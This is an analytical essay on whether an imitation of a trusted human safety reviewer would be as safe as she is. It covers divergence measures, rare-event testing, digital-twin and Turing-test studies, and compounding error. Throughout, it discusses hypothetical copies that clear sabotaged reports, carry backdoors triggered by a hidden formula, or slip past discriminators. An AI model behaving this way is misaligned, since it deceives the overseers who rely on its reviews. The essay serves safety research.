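Treating the copy's decisions as interventions remedies self-delusion but brings back the loyalty problem. A copy with a history stays loyal because it treats its first loyal decision as evidence about the person it is copying. If it treats its decisions as interventions, it discards that evidence and learns only from the world's responses. In a fair environment, these responses depend on what the reviewer did, not on whether she is loyal. The odds that she is loyal therefore stay at 99 to 1, and the copy has a new 1% chance of acting disloyally on each sabotaged report, just as if the laboratory had reset it.

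The two cases differ because the prize's location was a fact about the world, fixed before the model chose, while loyalty is a trait of the person being copied. A copy that has begun as the loyal version of her should therefore continue as that version. A good copy would settle her traits once and keep to them, but leave facts about the world open until it had evidence. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation "requires knowing the reasons behind actions", but the records don't show whether a decision came from the reviewer's traits or from what she knew. If she clears an incomplete report, she may be trusting by nature, or she may have seen the file.

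A copy can also avoid the choice by asking the person. The learner that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2022 updates only on actions the person chose. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to the person. Suppose the set contains one description of her as a loyal reviewer and one as a disloyal reviewer. For a sabotaged report, the loyal description gives clearing it a probability of 0, and the disloyal one gives rejecting it a probability of 0. The learner can do neither, so it asks her. If she rejects the report, the learner drops the disloyal description and rejects such reports itself from then on.

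In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues sum up this approach as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It requires the person to be available, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it well in a large language model. It also relies on her answer being honest, so a patient traitor could reject the first sabotaged report and approve a later one if the learner asked her again.

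## Almost equal distributions and rare harms

The proof that an exact copy is as safe as the person assumes that the two have equal output distributions, which no training method achieves. A copy whose distribution is almost equal will make nearly the same routine decisions. But a shift too small to notice in everyday work can multiply the chance that the copy does something the person almost never does.

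The reviewer might have a one-in-a-million chance of clearing a particular report that she recognizes as sabotaged. The chance that a nearly exact copy of her would clear it depends on how the laboratory measures "nearly".

### Four measures of a near match

The person produces output x with probability p(x), and the copy produces it with probability q(x). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and equals ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. In the example of the missing log file, the reviewer asked for the file 90% of the time and Copy B asked for it 98% of the time. No event's probability differs by more than those 8 percentage points, so the distance is 0.08.

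Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another:

KL(person‖copy) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The natural logarithm gives an answer in units called nats. For Copy B it is 0.104 nats, which is also the gap between Copy B's average training penalty (0.479) and that of Copy A, the perfect match (0.375). Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity:

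KL(copy‖person) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

This is 0.056 nats for Copy B. KL(person‖copy) grows mainly when the copy gives too little probability to things the person does, while KL(copy‖person) grows mainly when the copy does things the person rarely does.

The fourth measure is a bound on the ratio of probabilities. It is the smallest number c for which q(x) ≤ c × p(x) for every output x. For Copy B, c is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, because asking for the file is the only thing it does more often than the reviewer does.

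Here is the highest probability with which a copy could clear the sabotaged report if it met each standard:

| Standard the copy meets | If she never clears it | If she clears it once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(person‖copy) of 0.01 nats | 1% | 1% |
| KL(copy‖person) of 0.01 nats | 0 | 0.16% |
| Ratio of at most 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 in a million |

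The total variation row follows from the definition, since any event can gain up to 0.01. For the KL rows, sort all outputs into "clear the report" and "anything else". Merging outputs like this never increases a KL divergence. If the reviewer never clears the report and the copy does so with probability q, then KL(person‖copy) is at least −ln(1 − q), which means that

q ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

With a divergence of 0.01 nats, this is 0.995%, about 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate the laboratory was counting on. Keeping q below one in a million requires a divergence of about 0.000001 nats.

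In the other direction, a copy that ever does what the person never does has infinite divergence, so impossible acts stay impossible. Very unlikely acts get much weaker protection. If the person's probability is one in a million, the largest q that satisfies

q ln (q / 0.000001) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q) / 0.999999] ≤ 0.01

is about 0.00157, or nearly 1,600 times hers. Starting with a rarer act doesn't help much. An act she performs once in a billion times could still rise to about 0.08%, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

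Only the bound on the ratio limits the copy's probability of a rare act to a fixed multiple of the person's. The bound applies to every output, so it also applies to every set of outputs, however unlikely. A ratio of at most 1.01 guarantees a KL(copy‖person) of at most 0.01 nats, but the table shows that a KL that small does not guarantee a ratio of at most 1.01.

### What the laboratory can measure

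Training on records reduces KL(person‖copy), one of the two weaker measures in the table. Cohen and colleagues (2024) write that a small value in that direction is typically all one can expect from imitation. Even this value is hard to know, because the average penalty is the divergence plus the person's own unpredictability. A laboratory whose copy scores 0.385 can conclude that the divergence is 0.01 only if it knows that a perfect copy would score 0.375. Without knowing that, it can still tell which of two copies is closer to the reviewer, but not how close the better one is.

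The penalty is also an average over all the recorded reports. Suppose one in 1,000 is sabotaged and the copy matches the reviewer perfectly on the rest. An average divergence of 0.01 nats then allows 10 nats on each sabotaged report, so the copy could clear each one with probability 1 − exp(−10), or about 99.995%, and its average would still look excellent.

To compute KL(copy‖person), the laboratory would take outputs from the copy and estimate how probable each was for the person. Suppose that once in 1,000 times the copy does something strange that appears nowhere in the person's record. If she would also do it once in 1,000 times, it adds nothing to the divergence. If she would do it once in a billion times, it adds 0.014 nats, and if she would never do it, the divergence is infinite. A few thousand recorded decisions can't show whether she would do it once in a billion times or never.

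The problem disappears when a model takes the person's place, because developers can read a model's probabilities directly. They routinely use this direction of KL divergence when they train a language model to earn rewards. In the usual form, given in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), training maximizes the average reward minus a constant times KL(new model‖old model), to keep the new model from straying too far from the old one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of outputs that two small language models produce as rarely as once in a billion times. They altered a model's weights to make the rare output common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. A laboratory could in principle measure one of its copy's rare habits this way, but nobody can alter the reviewer to measure the same habit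 in her.

Cohen and colleagues show that training a copy on the person's records and then keeping the final system close to the copy can fail completely to keep the system close to the person. This method combines the two directions of KL divergence, but two small divergences don't guarantee that the system's divergence from the person is small. If the person never performs some act and the copy performs it 0.5% of the time, KL(person‖copy) is about 0.005 nats. A final system identical to the copy then has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from the person.

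They also prove that total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL divergence, even when it is measured from a perfect copy. Suppose developers reward a system for its score and let it move 0.01 in total variation from the reviewer's distribution. The system will move one percentage point of probability onto the highest-scoring action, even if the reviewer never takes that action. If the score is flawed, that action may be just what the developers wanted to prevent. A limit on KL(system‖person) would stop the system from taking any action that the reviewer never takes.

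The learner described earlier, which hands doubtful decisions back to the person, has a ratio bound of 1. As long as one of its descriptions of the person is true, it is never more likely to take an action on its own than she is to take it. A theorem extends this protection to unlikely events in general.

### The robot whose best imitation is to fail

These measures assume that a close match is available. Christiano's Arbital essay against mimicry describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

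Christiano writes that, on many natural definitions of imitation, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. This maximizes the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, because the person never succeeds slowly.

The four measures don't all agree with him, but none of them leads to a robot that reliably stacks blocks. KL(robot‖person) is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly. The ratio bound is 20 for the first robot and infinite for the second. KL(person‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because it can never stack the blocks in 3 seconds as the person does. Total variation distance is 0.95 both for a robot that always fails and for one that stacks slowly 95% of the time, and it rises if the robot succeeds more often than that. So the two measures that best protect against rare harms, KL(robot‖person)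 and the ratio bound, are the ones that select the robot that always fails, because they are infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, including stacking the blocks slowly.

A copy of the reviewer has no clumsy arm and can type anything she can, but it may still lack her insight. Suppose she finds and names a subtle flaw in 95% of flawed reports and mistakenly clears the other 5%. A copy that can't find such flaws could safely reject the flawed reports with the comment "I don't understand this result", but she never writes that. By the same arithmetic, the copy imitates her most closely by clearing every flawed report.

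Christiano concluded that an imperfect imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what the user would do, and that people shouldn't want that guarantee, because the right behavior for the robot is something the user never does. He thought it was sensible to fall back on maximizing a score, but he still wanted to repair imitation because maximization has its own problems.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a fix. The person always completes the task, but tries to make the work look like the machine's. The machine tries to make its work look like the person's, and a second AI system tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then match a successful attempt. The method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. It fails for movement, for example, if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl. It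 also changes what the machine copies. Colleagues vetted the reviewer while she worked in her own way, and she might be less reliable when she works in a way chosen to suit a machine.

### Being as good as someone and being just like them

Yudkowsky's claim that imitating someone exactly is harder than surpassing them explains why near matches matter so much. Besides the Go master, who is easier to beat than to copy, he gave the example of a pocket calculator in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would require all of the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own. Eli, a forum reader, explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

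An inexact imitation loses safety as the match gets worse, and Yudkowsky thought the rate depended on how the mismatch was measured. If a close match only meant that the outputs differed by small amounts, he expected the guarantee to fail fast against a clever adversary, which could choose the small changes that do the most damage. He also considered a dishonest predictor that moves one-millionth of its probability onto harmful messages. Each comparison with a real person then provides only about a millionth of a nat of evidence against it. A million comparisons make it less credible by a factor of about 2.7, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million. In the plan he was criticizing, each comparison would take a day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could expose each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of comparisons.

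Christiano's main reply was that most errors don't need to be removed. He expected imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to make sure that being much less capable than the person didn't make them dangerous. A commenter also thought the imitation could be significantly imperfect if the system only had to be useful, accept correction and avoid catastrophes. The commenter had discussed with Christiano whether humans could serve aliens in this way. The commenter at first doubted it, because people might need to learn countless details of alien life to avoid a disaster, but later came to think it was feasible, because they believed there were few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most were easy to recognize in advance.

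A copy can differ from a person in harmless ways, as the reply says, but none of the four measures distinguishes harmless differences from harmful ones. Suppose the reviewer calls a log file "missing" half the time and "absent" the other half. A copy that writes "missing" 57% of the time has a KL(person‖copy) of about 0.01 nats. So does a copy that chooses its words exactly as she does but clears 1% of the sabotaged reports that she would always reject. A laboratory that knows only the size of the divergence can't rule out the second copy. To rely on the reply, it needs separate evidence about which errors the copy makes.

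One response is to compare the imitator with the person only on the features that matter. jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggested matching chosen features of a person's answers, such as the mean and variance of the numbers they write down. The imitator would fit a bell curve to the numbers and draw its answers from the curve. This can go wrong in rare outputs. If the reviewer scores risks from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 1.2% of the imitator's scores will be below 0 or above 10, which she would never write. jessicat warns that the proposal's safety is unclear, because the system may be acting dangerously wherever it departs from the way a human would do the task.

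### Rare failures in simulated robots and traffic

The calculations so far give worst cases. Experiments can show whether real imitators have rare failures more often than the people or systems they copy.

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test. The experts were neural networks that controlled simulated bodies, and each imitator learned to fool another network that was trained to tell its actions from the expert's. The researchers ran each system 50 times on each of five tasks, scored how badly each run went, and averaged the scores of the worst tenth. On an arm-reaching task, the imitator averaged 13.25 and the expert 6.34. The imitator was also worse on three other tasks, but better on a walking task. These averages are rough because each covers only five runs. When the researchers added a penalty for bad runs, which plain imitation lacks, the imitator's worst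 runs improved on all five tasks and were better than the expert's on three.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* addresses the same problem, noting that standard methods aim to match an expert's average results and ignore how widely those results vary. It proves that matching the whole distribution of results can be infeasible when closeness is measured by total variation distance. In one constructed task with 11 possible situations and 10 steps, nearly a billion demonstrations would leave any learner at an average distance of at least 0.18 from the expert's distribution, even if the learner knew exactly how the environment worked. The paper therefore uses Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the results are. If this distance is ε, the average result in the worst tenth of cases can differ from the expert's by at most 10ε. For the worst millionth, the limit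 is a million times ε, which is too loose to be useful for the rarest harms.

Traffic simulators allow a test with real people, because developers train simulated drivers on recordings of human ones. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) examines the top two entries in a 2024 contest run by the robotaxi company Waymo. Both closely reproduced recorded driving and scored well on measures of how similar their distributions were to the human ones. But their simulated drivers collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded humans rarely or never did either.

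The scenarios last nine seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 125 meters. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an estimate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, or about one per 200,000 stretches of 125 meters. The comparison is rough because a scenario can contain dozens of vehicles, but even with 64 cars in every scenario, human drivers would crash in about one scenario in 3,000, or 0.03%.

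Cornelisse and colleagues trained their own drivers without imitation, by having them practice among copies of themselves. The drivers earned rewards for reaching a destination without hitting anything or leaving the road, but not for driving like people. In 10,000 new scenarios, they collided 0.44% of the time and left the road 0.31% of the time. This fits Yudkowsky's claim, at least for driving, because it was easier to train drivers to avoid crashes than to train an imitation close enough to have the same skill.

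Overall similarity to human driving can be a poor guide to collisions. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compared seven simulators on how far their patterns of acceleration and jerk were from those in recorded human driving, and on a collision score, where lower is better. The paper's own system, also called AutoWorld, did best on both, with a distance of 0.266 and a collision score of 8.14. Among the other six, the two rankings had little relation to each other. A simulator with a distance of 0.355 had the worst collision score, 36.93, while one with a distance of 0.472 had the best of the six, 23.81. AutoWorld's low collision score may not come from closer imitation alone, because when the system generates traffic, it gives less weight to simulated drives that include collisions.

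## What tests of a copy can establish

A laboratory cannot observe output distributions directly, so to check whether its copy matches the reviewer, it has to collect answers from both and test whether any person or program can tell them apart. If none can, the two are indistinguishable to those judges, given the time and information they had. The proof requires more, because it assumes that the copy and the reviewer have equal output distributions after every history.

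### Indistinguishable to a particular judge

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, turns indistinguishability into a number. A judge tries to say which answers came from the person and which from the copy, and the judge's advantage is

|2 × accuracy − 1|

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of 0. A judge who is always right has an advantage of 1, and so does one who is always wrong, because reversing the verdicts would make them all correct. An advantage means little without the conditions of the test, such as whether the judge knows the person and how many questions the judge may ask. Brunet treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different instruments. Ten exchanges over six months are also a different test from ten thousand in a week.

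Total variation distance, one of the four measures in the last section, is how much more often the best possible judge would be right than wrong when shown one answer that is equally likely to come from the copy or the reviewer. It was 0.08 for Copy B, which asks for the missing log file 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the reviewer. The judge's best strategy is to say "copy" whenever the answer is a request for the file, which is right 54% of the time. With 100 separate answers from the same source to reports missing a log file, a judge who says "copy" when at least 95 are requests for the file is right about 96% of the time. However, no number of answers about missing log files would show the judge how the copy handles sabotage.

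### What a discriminator would notice

The judge can also be a program, called a discriminator, such as the network that the imitators in the RAIL experiments learned to fool.

Some defenders of imitation argue for its safety by saying that a copy of a corrigible person, one who lets others correct them or stop their work, would also be corrigible. If it weren't, it would sometimes do things the person wouldn't, and a good enough discriminator would notice. Suppose the reviewer could take over the laboratory by force. She has never done so, and even a simple discriminator could infer that she probably wouldn't in a new situation either, so it would detect a copy that tried.

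The argument works best for crude misbehavior like this. A copy might instead gain influence through a series of approvals that each look defensible. To catch that, defenders would want a discriminator that is at least as capable as the copy and can read its internal states. They reason that noticing a bad plan should be no harder than thinking of it. But deliberately hidden behavior can be much harder to find than to create. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can make a model behave differently on inputs that no efficient test would find.

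Randomness can hide a difference too. The reviewer clears 2% of reports that lack a log file. One copy could choose its 2% at random each time. A second copy could apply a complicated formula to the report's text and clear the report if the result ends in 00 or 01. A discriminator that sees only the decisions, and doesn't know the formula, would find the right frequency in both cases. But somebody who knows the formula can reword a dangerous report until the second copy clears it. That copy is not an exact match, since its chance of clearing any given report is either 0 or 1 rather than 2%.

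The argument also covers only situations in which somebody compares the copy with the person. If no sabotaged report ever comes up in training, the discriminator never checks how the copy would handle one, and the copy can pass whatever it would do. Some people hope that training will fill this gap by itself, by finding a simple model of the person, which they think would not include exotic hidden behavior. Others worry that simplicity would instead favor a system that plans toward a goal, since that may be simpler than a long list of a person's responses. Neither view comes from testing the copy, so a laboratory that relied on one would need separate evidence for it.

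### How many tests a rare failure needs

The laboratory could instead test directly for the failure it fears. Suppose it gives the copy n sabotaged reports, picked at random from the kinds the laboratory expects to receive, and the copy clears none of them. If the copy's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A clean run of 1,000 tests gives a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires a clean run of about three million.

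A copy that does 10,000 reviews a day would need 300 days to review three million reports, or less time on more computers. Producing that many realistic sabotaged reports would be harder. The test is also very strict. A copy with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would get through all three million reports without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a copy would need a failure rate of about one in 60 million.

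Developers can partly get around the limit if the copy gives its decision immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. They can then read its probability of clearing a report directly, and could spot a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the copy to clear the report. But they would still have to choose which reports to test. Suppose one sabotaged report in 10 million uses a trick that fools the copy every time. Three million random tests would have a 74% chance of never including the trick. The laboratory could well be correct in concluding that the copy's average failure rate is below one in a million, but a saboteur who discovered the trick would use it in every report.

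### How closely models predict particular people

Most studies that compare a model with a particular person use surveys, because researchers can easily ask the person the same questions again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview.

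The 2024 version of the study reported an accuracy equal to 85% of the participants' consistency with themselves, according to Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Park's team has since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations and adding people's answers to other survey questions:

| Source of the predicted answer | Agreement with the person's first answer |
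|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same material and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model's 72.8% is about 92% of the participants' own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% by that standard, so the model closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap.

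Closing the whole gap still wouldn't demonstrate an exact match, because this kind of score rewards a copy for being too predictable. Take the reviewer and the missing log file again, with her probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If she handled the same report twice and didn't remember the first time, her two answers would agree with probability

0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.82

An exact copy would agree with her only as often as she would agree with herself if asked again. A copy that always asked for the file would agree with her 90% of the time and so score higher than the exact copy, even though it would never do the other two things she sometimes does. Brunet argues that a long-term test should compare the whole range of responses a person might give, not just the path the person happened to take.

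Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the model that had both the interview and the survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. The model that had only demographic facts was off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. So people were fairly consistent, but knowing a lot about them didn't help the model predict what they would do. For the laboratory, the poor results on the games matter more than the good results on the survey, because a reviewer's decisions have consequences, as the choices in the games did, and hers are far larger.

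The interviews also covered some of the same topics as the survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on less familiar subjects, ranging from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the same Americans whose twins Wang and colleagues had studied. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. The full twins, which were given all of a person's earlier answers, scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly lower, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

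They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins capture differences between people. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. Park's survey results may differ partly because that study used a newer model. But the new questions were also further from anything the twins had been told, and a report on an unfamiliar kind of experiment would likewise be far from anything the reviewer's copy had been told.

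An average can also hide a large error on a particular decision. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same data with several newer models and found average accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. One task used a vaccine scenario to test omission bias, the tendency to accept harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in this scenario, but twins built with five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In another task, one option was always the better bet. Every model chose it, but only 30% of people did.

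The twins' choices may well have been more sensible, but if a laboratory trusts its reviewer partly because she is reluctant to act when she isn't sure, a copy without that reluctance lacks one of the reasons for that trust. Refusing the vaccine is also a common response, which is much easier to check than something a person does once in a million times. Park's participants gave about 158,000 answers to the main survey questions, too few to measure a one-in-a-million habit, and none of the questions gave anyone a chance to do serious harm.

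Comparisons with records of behavior also suggest that models don't distinguish well between people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared real users' behavior with simulations of it. A real user's behavior varied 0.29 times as much between occasions as behavior varied between users. For simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, so each one differed from itself nearly as much as from the others. The models also overestimated by 40–60% how often people would engage with what they saw.

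### Copies of experts

The laboratory wants to copy an expert, whose colleagues can be demanding judges. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers further trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, collecting four answers from the model to each. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. McIlroy-Young reports in *Mimetic models* that ordinary participants got only about 1.2 out of 5 right, when guessing would give 1. The experts could therefore often identify Dennett's answers, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

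A newer model would probably imitate Dennett's writing better. Whether it would think about a new problem as he did is a separate matter, and Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to measure this for AI researchers. Their main experiments used 100 researchers. They gave a model each person's earlier papers and asked it to work through a problem from the person's latest topic as that person would. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the result from 1 to 5 on five aspects of the researcher's thinking, such as typical assumptions, preferred strategies and approaches the researcher had criticized. Here are the averages of the five scores for two of the models:

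| What the model received | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| The researcher's own earlier papers | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| The researcher's real reasoning on the problem | 3.71 | 4.17 |

Models given the right person's papers scored about 0.2 points higher than models given the wrong person's, but only 0.04 points higher than models given no papers. The difference therefore came mostly from the wrong papers lowering the scores, and the right ones helped little on a new topic. A small language model did the scoring, so human specialists might disagree, and the two imitators in the table are no longer among the best. This is still the closest of these studies to what the proposal needs, because a copied safety researcher would spend much of its time on new problems.

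Human specialists may not be the strictest judges either. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts and several AI systems tried to tell which of 32 research proposals AI had written. The experts identified between 72% and 84% of the AI-written ones, depending on which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 each classified all 32 correctly without being told how many were AI-written. A laboratory that used only human judges could therefore miss differences that an existing AI system would find.

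### Passing for somebody

In the standard version of the Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 284 participants. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. In a later round with 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time.

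GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by the usual standard, which is that judges do no better than chance at identifying the human. By Brunet's measure, though, the judges had an advantage of 0.46, because they could tell the person and the machine apart but were usually wrong about which was which. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real human does.

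Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish text to learn from. They had judges question ChatGPT 5.2 and a person in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is about what guessing would produce, but 36 verdicts are too few to show that the judges had no ability to tell the model from the person. At 95% confidence, right verdicts could still outnumber wrong ones by as much as 36 percentage points over many more games.

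These machines only had to pass for a human being, not for anyone in particular, and no judge knew the person beforehand. A colleague who had worked with the reviewer for ten years would have a much better chance of detecting her copy, at least in the kinds of work they had shared.

### Whether people's ways of judging each other work on a copy

The reviewer's colleagues trust her without three million tests, because of what they have seen of her and what they know about people in general. One argument holds that people also judge each other by subtle signs, such as nervousness when lying, which are hard for most people to fake because human evolution shaped both the signs and people's responses to them. A machine has no such history, and its developers may have trained it to sound human and win approval, so it can seem frank and careful for reasons unrelated to honesty. Similarly, passing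 the bar exam is good evidence that a person has the other knowledge a lawyer needs, but weaker evidence that a machine does.

The Turing tests give this argument some support, but only indirectly, because the judges were looking for a machine rather than a liar. Half of the Finnish judges began by relying on language, and one of them chose an answer because it had a missing comma and a colloquial word like "gonna". Wrong verdicts led by 35 percentage points when judges relied on language, while right verdicts led by 29 points when they relied on what they knew or assumed about the abilities of language models. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences tended to work worst. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but people don't use these methods to check whether a colleague is honest.

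The familiar signs of trustworthiness would be as reliable for an exact copy as they are for the reviewer. Suppose people who admit small mistakes, as she does, are also less likely to clear a sabotaged report. If that is a good reason to trust her, it is an equally good reason to trust a system that acts as she does after every history. An approximate copy has to learn the two habits separately. The record may contain thousands of examples of how she talks about her mistakes and no sabotaged reports, so the copy could admit mistakes as she does but clear a sabotaged report that she would have stopped.

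A copy is easier to test than a person in some ways. The laboratory can show it the same report a thousand times and reset it after each one, or offer it a bribe without damaging a working relationship. It can also examine the copy's internal computations, although researchers only partly understand them. These methods can reveal a bad copy without relying on human signs of honesty. But the laboratory would have to offer the reviewer the bribe too to find out whether the copy matches her, and after the second or third offer she would realize she was being tested.

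## Errors over long sequences of actions

Research can take thousands of steps, and each output affects what the copy sees next. Suppose the laboratory asks its copy of the reviewer to audit a large experiment in 100 steps, such as opening files, checking figures and writing notes. At step 12, the copy misreads a table and notes that the experiment stayed within a safety limit. The reviewer would not have made this mistake, so none of her recorded audits contains such a note. From step 13 on, the copy has no examples of what she would do. In what researchers call compounding error, it may trust the note, skip a related check and write a second false note, which takes it even further from the recorded cases.

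### Why losses can grow with the square of a task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Each step can cost between 0 and 1, so the largest possible loss is T. Let ε be the copy's error rate, meaning the chance that it acts differently from the person at a given step, averaged over the situations the person reaches. The bound follows in three steps:

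1. Until its first slip, the copy has done what the person would have done, so it is still in situations the person reaches. The chance that the first slip comes at step t is therefore at most the error rate at step t.
2. After a slip, the worst the copy can do is fail at every remaining step, which costs at most T.
3. The error rates at all the steps add up to Tε, so the average extra loss is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

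If the person's choices vary, the same argument works with the total variation distance at each step as the error rate.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 out of a maximum loss of 100. The actual loss depends on when the copy slips and whether it recovers:

| How the copy slips | Average extra loss |
|---|---|
| Equally often at every step, recovering at once | 0.1 |
| Equally often at every step, never recovering | 4.9 |
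| Only at the first step, never recovering | 10 |

In the middle row, the chance that the copy has slipped by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to 4.9 over 100 steps. In the last row, the copy slips 10% of the time at the first step and never afterward, which still averages 0.001 per step. It loses everything in one task out of ten, so the bound can't be lower in general. The loss is much worse on longer tasks. Over 1,000 steps, a copy that slips equally often at every step and never recovers loses about 37% of the maximum.

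The square appears because a slip can spoil every later step. If the laboratory cares only about a single disaster, the copy's chance of causing it exceeds the person's by at most Tε, because any extra risk requires at least one slip. In this example that limit is 10%, which is far too high for a disaster the person would cause once in a million tasks.

Errors can also build up without an obvious slip. In a discussion with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an important remark that a person would make in at least one of 100 rounds of giving commands to an AI. In any one round, the best single guess is that the person won't make it, but leaving it out of all 100 rounds could be catastrophic. If the reviewer has a 1% chance per round of objecting to a plan, she has a 63% chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds. A copy whose chance per round is just half a percentage point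 lower has a 39% chance. Yudkowsky expected the reply that a good predictor would notice the missing remark by the last round. He answered that an imperfect one might not, and that there might be no last round, just a gradual decline.

### Having the person correct the copy

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers train a copy on the person's records and let it attempt the task. The person then says what they would have done in each situation the copy reached. Developers add these answers to the records, retrain the copy and repeat. In the audit, the reviewer would open the file with the false note and show the copy what to do next, which might be to check the table again.

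The benefit depends on how easily the person can repair a mistake. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the person takes over immediately afterward. If the copy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, its average extra loss is at most uTε. If the reviewer can always repair a mistake with an added loss of at most 3, the limit for the 100-step audit is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3, compared with 10 before. But if the wrong action is to approve an experiment that nobody can stop, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again.

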